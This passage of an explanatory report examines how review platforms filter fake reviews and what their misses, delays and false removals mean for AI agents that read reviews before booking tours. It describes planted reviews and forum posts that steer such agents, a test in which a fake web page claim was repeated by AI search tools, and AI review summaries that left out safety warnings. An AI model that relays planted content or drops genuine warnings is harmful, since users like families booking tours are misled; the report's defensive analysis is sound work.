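No platform can calculate its filter's recall, because none knows how many fakes people submitted. Trustpilot's 7.8 million removals could have come from a very good filter or a poor one. The table assumes that every review Trustpilot removed was fake.

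| If Trustpilot's recall was | Fakes it missed | Fake share of the remaining reviews | Chance of a fake on a page of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4 million | 0.7% | 28% |
| 80% | 2.0 million | 3.1% | 80% |
| 50% | 7.8 million | 12.5% | More than 99% |

A rise in removals, such as Trustpilot's 73% increase in one year, could likewise mean more fakes, better detection or both. A Tripadvisor representative told NBC DFW that improvements to the company's system were a bigger reason for the rise in its detections.

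Percentages of what a platform caught can be even more misleading. Amazon reported that its own detection, rather than user complaints, led to more than 99% of its enforcement against reviews in 2020. That figure would have been the same if Amazon and its customers had both missed a million more fakes.

Reports from readers reveal some of a filter's misses. Tripadvisor's members disputed 244,000 reviews in 2024, and the company removed 28% of them, about 68,000 reviews that its earlier checks had let through. Earlier, Tripadvisor removed 730 five-star reviews of a hotel in Jordan shortly after a British consumer group, Which? (2019), said they looked suspicious. Tripadvisor said the group's analysis was based on a flawed understanding of fake reviews.

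A better test is to buy fake reviews and see whether the filters catch them. Walsh's *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes how Which? did this in about 2022 with an invented business. A broker posted 19 reviews on Google within a week and 11 on Facebook in one day. Within three weeks, the business had 19 five-star reviews on Trustpilot and a score of 4.6, compared with a category average of 3.6. The test does not give a recall figure, because the platforms may have blocked other attempts by the broker. But the filters missed fakes that group detection might have caught, since many of the Facebook profiles had reviewed the same businesses.

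### Minutes to read, weeks to remove

None of the platforms' totals show how long a fake stayed online. A delay in removing a fake does little lasting harm to a star average, which recovers once the fake is gone. But an agent may read the fake within minutes and book a tour, and removing the review later will not cancel the booking.

The average number of fakes on a page equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each one lasts. If an attacker posts two a week and each survives for two weeks, the page has about four fakes at any time. Even if the platform eventually removes every fake, for a recall of 100%, agents visiting the page will still find about four. If it removed each fake within a day, the average would be about 0.3. Zhang and colleagues expect that attackers on heavily moderated forums may have to keep reposting, but they did not measure how long planted posts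 survive.

An AI browser can read a review as soon as the site publishes it. Other agents have to wait for a search engine to index the text, which may not take long. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) describes a test in which the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website claiming that he was a champion hot-dog eater. By the next day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim. The lag probably hampers moderators too, because a search engine may keep showing an old snippet after the platform has removed the post.

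In the Which? investigation, removal was much slower than that. Facebook first removed 18 of the 29 fake profiles that Which? reported, and took more than a month to remove the rest. These results are old, and platforms may be faster now. In April 2026, Google announced an upgrade that it said would stop more suspicious reviews before they went live. If Google detects a sudden spike of spam, it will remove the fakes and pause new reviews of the business.

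Group detection tends to add to the delay, because the platform may not recognise a campaign until three or four of its reviews have appeared. An agent could protect itself by ignoring reviews less than two weeks old, but it would then miss a warning posted yesterday about a broken seat belt.

### What the law asks of platforms

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule against fake reviews took effect in October 2024. Trustpilot's chief executive wrote in Fortune (2024) that knowing violators face civil penalties of up to $50,000. The rule targets businesses that create, buy or sell fake reviews and exempts those that only host other people's reviews, so it does not require platforms to filter.

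Since April 2025, British law has required any business that publishes consumer reviews to take "reasonable and proportionate" measures to prevent and remove fakes, including reviews that conceal a payment. EU consumer law requires less. A business that displays reviews must disclose whether and how it checks that they come from real customers, and it may claim that they do only if it has taken reasonable steps to check. Business Quarter reports that Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

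The "reasonable and proportionate" standard sets no minimum recall or deadline for removal. A platform could arguably comply with a filter that protects star averages but not agents. The British duty also covers companies outside the review business that publish review information, but it is unclear whether it covers an assistant that summarises reviews for one user.

People can challenge some moderation decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, an EU dispute body that now also handles Google Maps reviews, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). When it could examine the content, it overturned about three quarters of the platforms' decisions. That is not an error rate for review filters, because it covers every kind of post and only contested decisions.

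### Losing the only warning

In the example at the start, the filter removed 45 genuine reviews, more than twice the number of fakes it missed. If it removed them at random, the star average would barely change, and an agent could do without a few more comments about a friendly guide. Losing a rare warning does more harm. Suppose 100 reviews of a jeep tour average 4.5 stars, and one of them gives one star and reports that the back seats have no belts. Removing that review raises the average only to 4.54, but it also removes the only warning about the belts, which a family with two children would need.

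The chance of losing that review is probably well above 5%, because behavioural detectors treat an extreme rating from a new account as suspicious.

Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that the corroboration rule has a similar drawback, because it also holds back a genuine warning from one source until others support it. They did not test the rule on real hazards. Suppose, as before, that an agent ignores any hazard reported in less than 20% of reviews, and a company with 116 reviews lets its certification lapse. The company takes 100 customers a month, and one in ten writes a review. Even if every new reviewer reported the lapse, it would take almost three months to reach the necessary 29 warnings, and about 290 people would have taken the tour by then.

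The rule is still safer than deletion because the agent can tell the family about the unverified claim, and in the tests by Zendel and colleagues it nearly always did. That helps only if the family reads the note before the agent makes a booking.

Real warnings already get lost when software summarises reviews. Euronews' *Tripadvisor AI review summaries are 'potentially life-threatening'* (July 2026) covered a consumer watchdog's finding that Tripadvisor's AI summaries gave glowing accounts of dangerous hotels. Meier's *Tripadvisor* (2026) reported that the summaries often left out food poisoning and harassment. The original reviews were still on the site, but an agent that read only the summaries would have missed these warnings, just as if a filter had deleted the reviews.

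### Small businesses and sudden attention

Filtering errors matter more to a business with few reviews. Suppose a new tour company has eight honest reviews, six from people who have never reviewed anything else. A filter that hides first-time reviewers leaves two, and a single fake that gets through then makes up a third of the visible reviews.

A missed fake can also do more damage to a small business. Walsh describes a sole trader whose Facebook rating fell overnight from five stars to below three after 11 fake negative reviews. If the rating was a plain average and each fake gave one star, he had at most ten genuine reviews. His customers reported the fakes, but Facebook replied that they did not break its rules. The fake reviews were still up a month after Which? took up the case.

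When a business suddenly attracts attention, for example through news coverage, Yelp may temporarily stop people from posting reviews and put an alert on the business's page. In 2025 it placed about 1,450 such alerts in the United States and removed more than 80,000 reviews, about 55 per alert. Three quarters of the incidents followed viral social media posts. Most of the people who post during these surges have probably never been customers, so pausing reviews protects the star average well.

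But suppose a local newspaper reports that a jeep has overturned. Fifty people who have never taken the tour post angry reviews, and five past customers write that their own jeep had bad brakes. A pause keeps out all 55 reviews. An agent may lose little if it also searches the news, because the newspaper's report is independent and better evidence than most reviews. An agent that can read the alert could also take it as a reason to search for the cause before booking.

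### Blocking everything that users write

An agent's developer can avoid planted reviews and comments by discarding all user-generated content, but the false-positive rate for honest posts is then 100%. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by blocking eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, and running all 176 questions with and without the block.

| Average per question | No block | User-generated content blocked |
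|---|---|---|
| Web addresses retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length of the report | 547 words | 514 words |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

A language model scored quality on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. Diversity is one minus the average similarity of the sources' embeddings. Quality and diversity fell only slightly, although Co-STORM ran no extra searches to replace what it had lost.

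Zhang and colleagues doubt that these measures capture how much harm a filter's mistakes do. They think the quality score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, which depends little on its sources. The diversity measure also misses some of what distinguishes a forum post from an official page, such as informal language and first-hand anecdotes. Neither measure accounts for whether a recommendation was right, so a report that omitted a genuine safety warning could score as well as one that included it. Results may also differ for other agents, particularly OmniThink, which retrieves fewer sources and relies more on user-generated content.

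The experiment blocked only eight sites, too few to settle the question for a family choosing a jeep tour. Tripadvisor, Yelp and Trustpilot were not among them, so planted reviews there would still have reached the agent. Blocking those too would leave the agent with little beyond the companies' own advertising, travel articles and official registers. A classifier that removed only suspicious posts would discard less, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it would also flag honest advice that mentions a brand. A family looking for a tour company needs reviews that name one.
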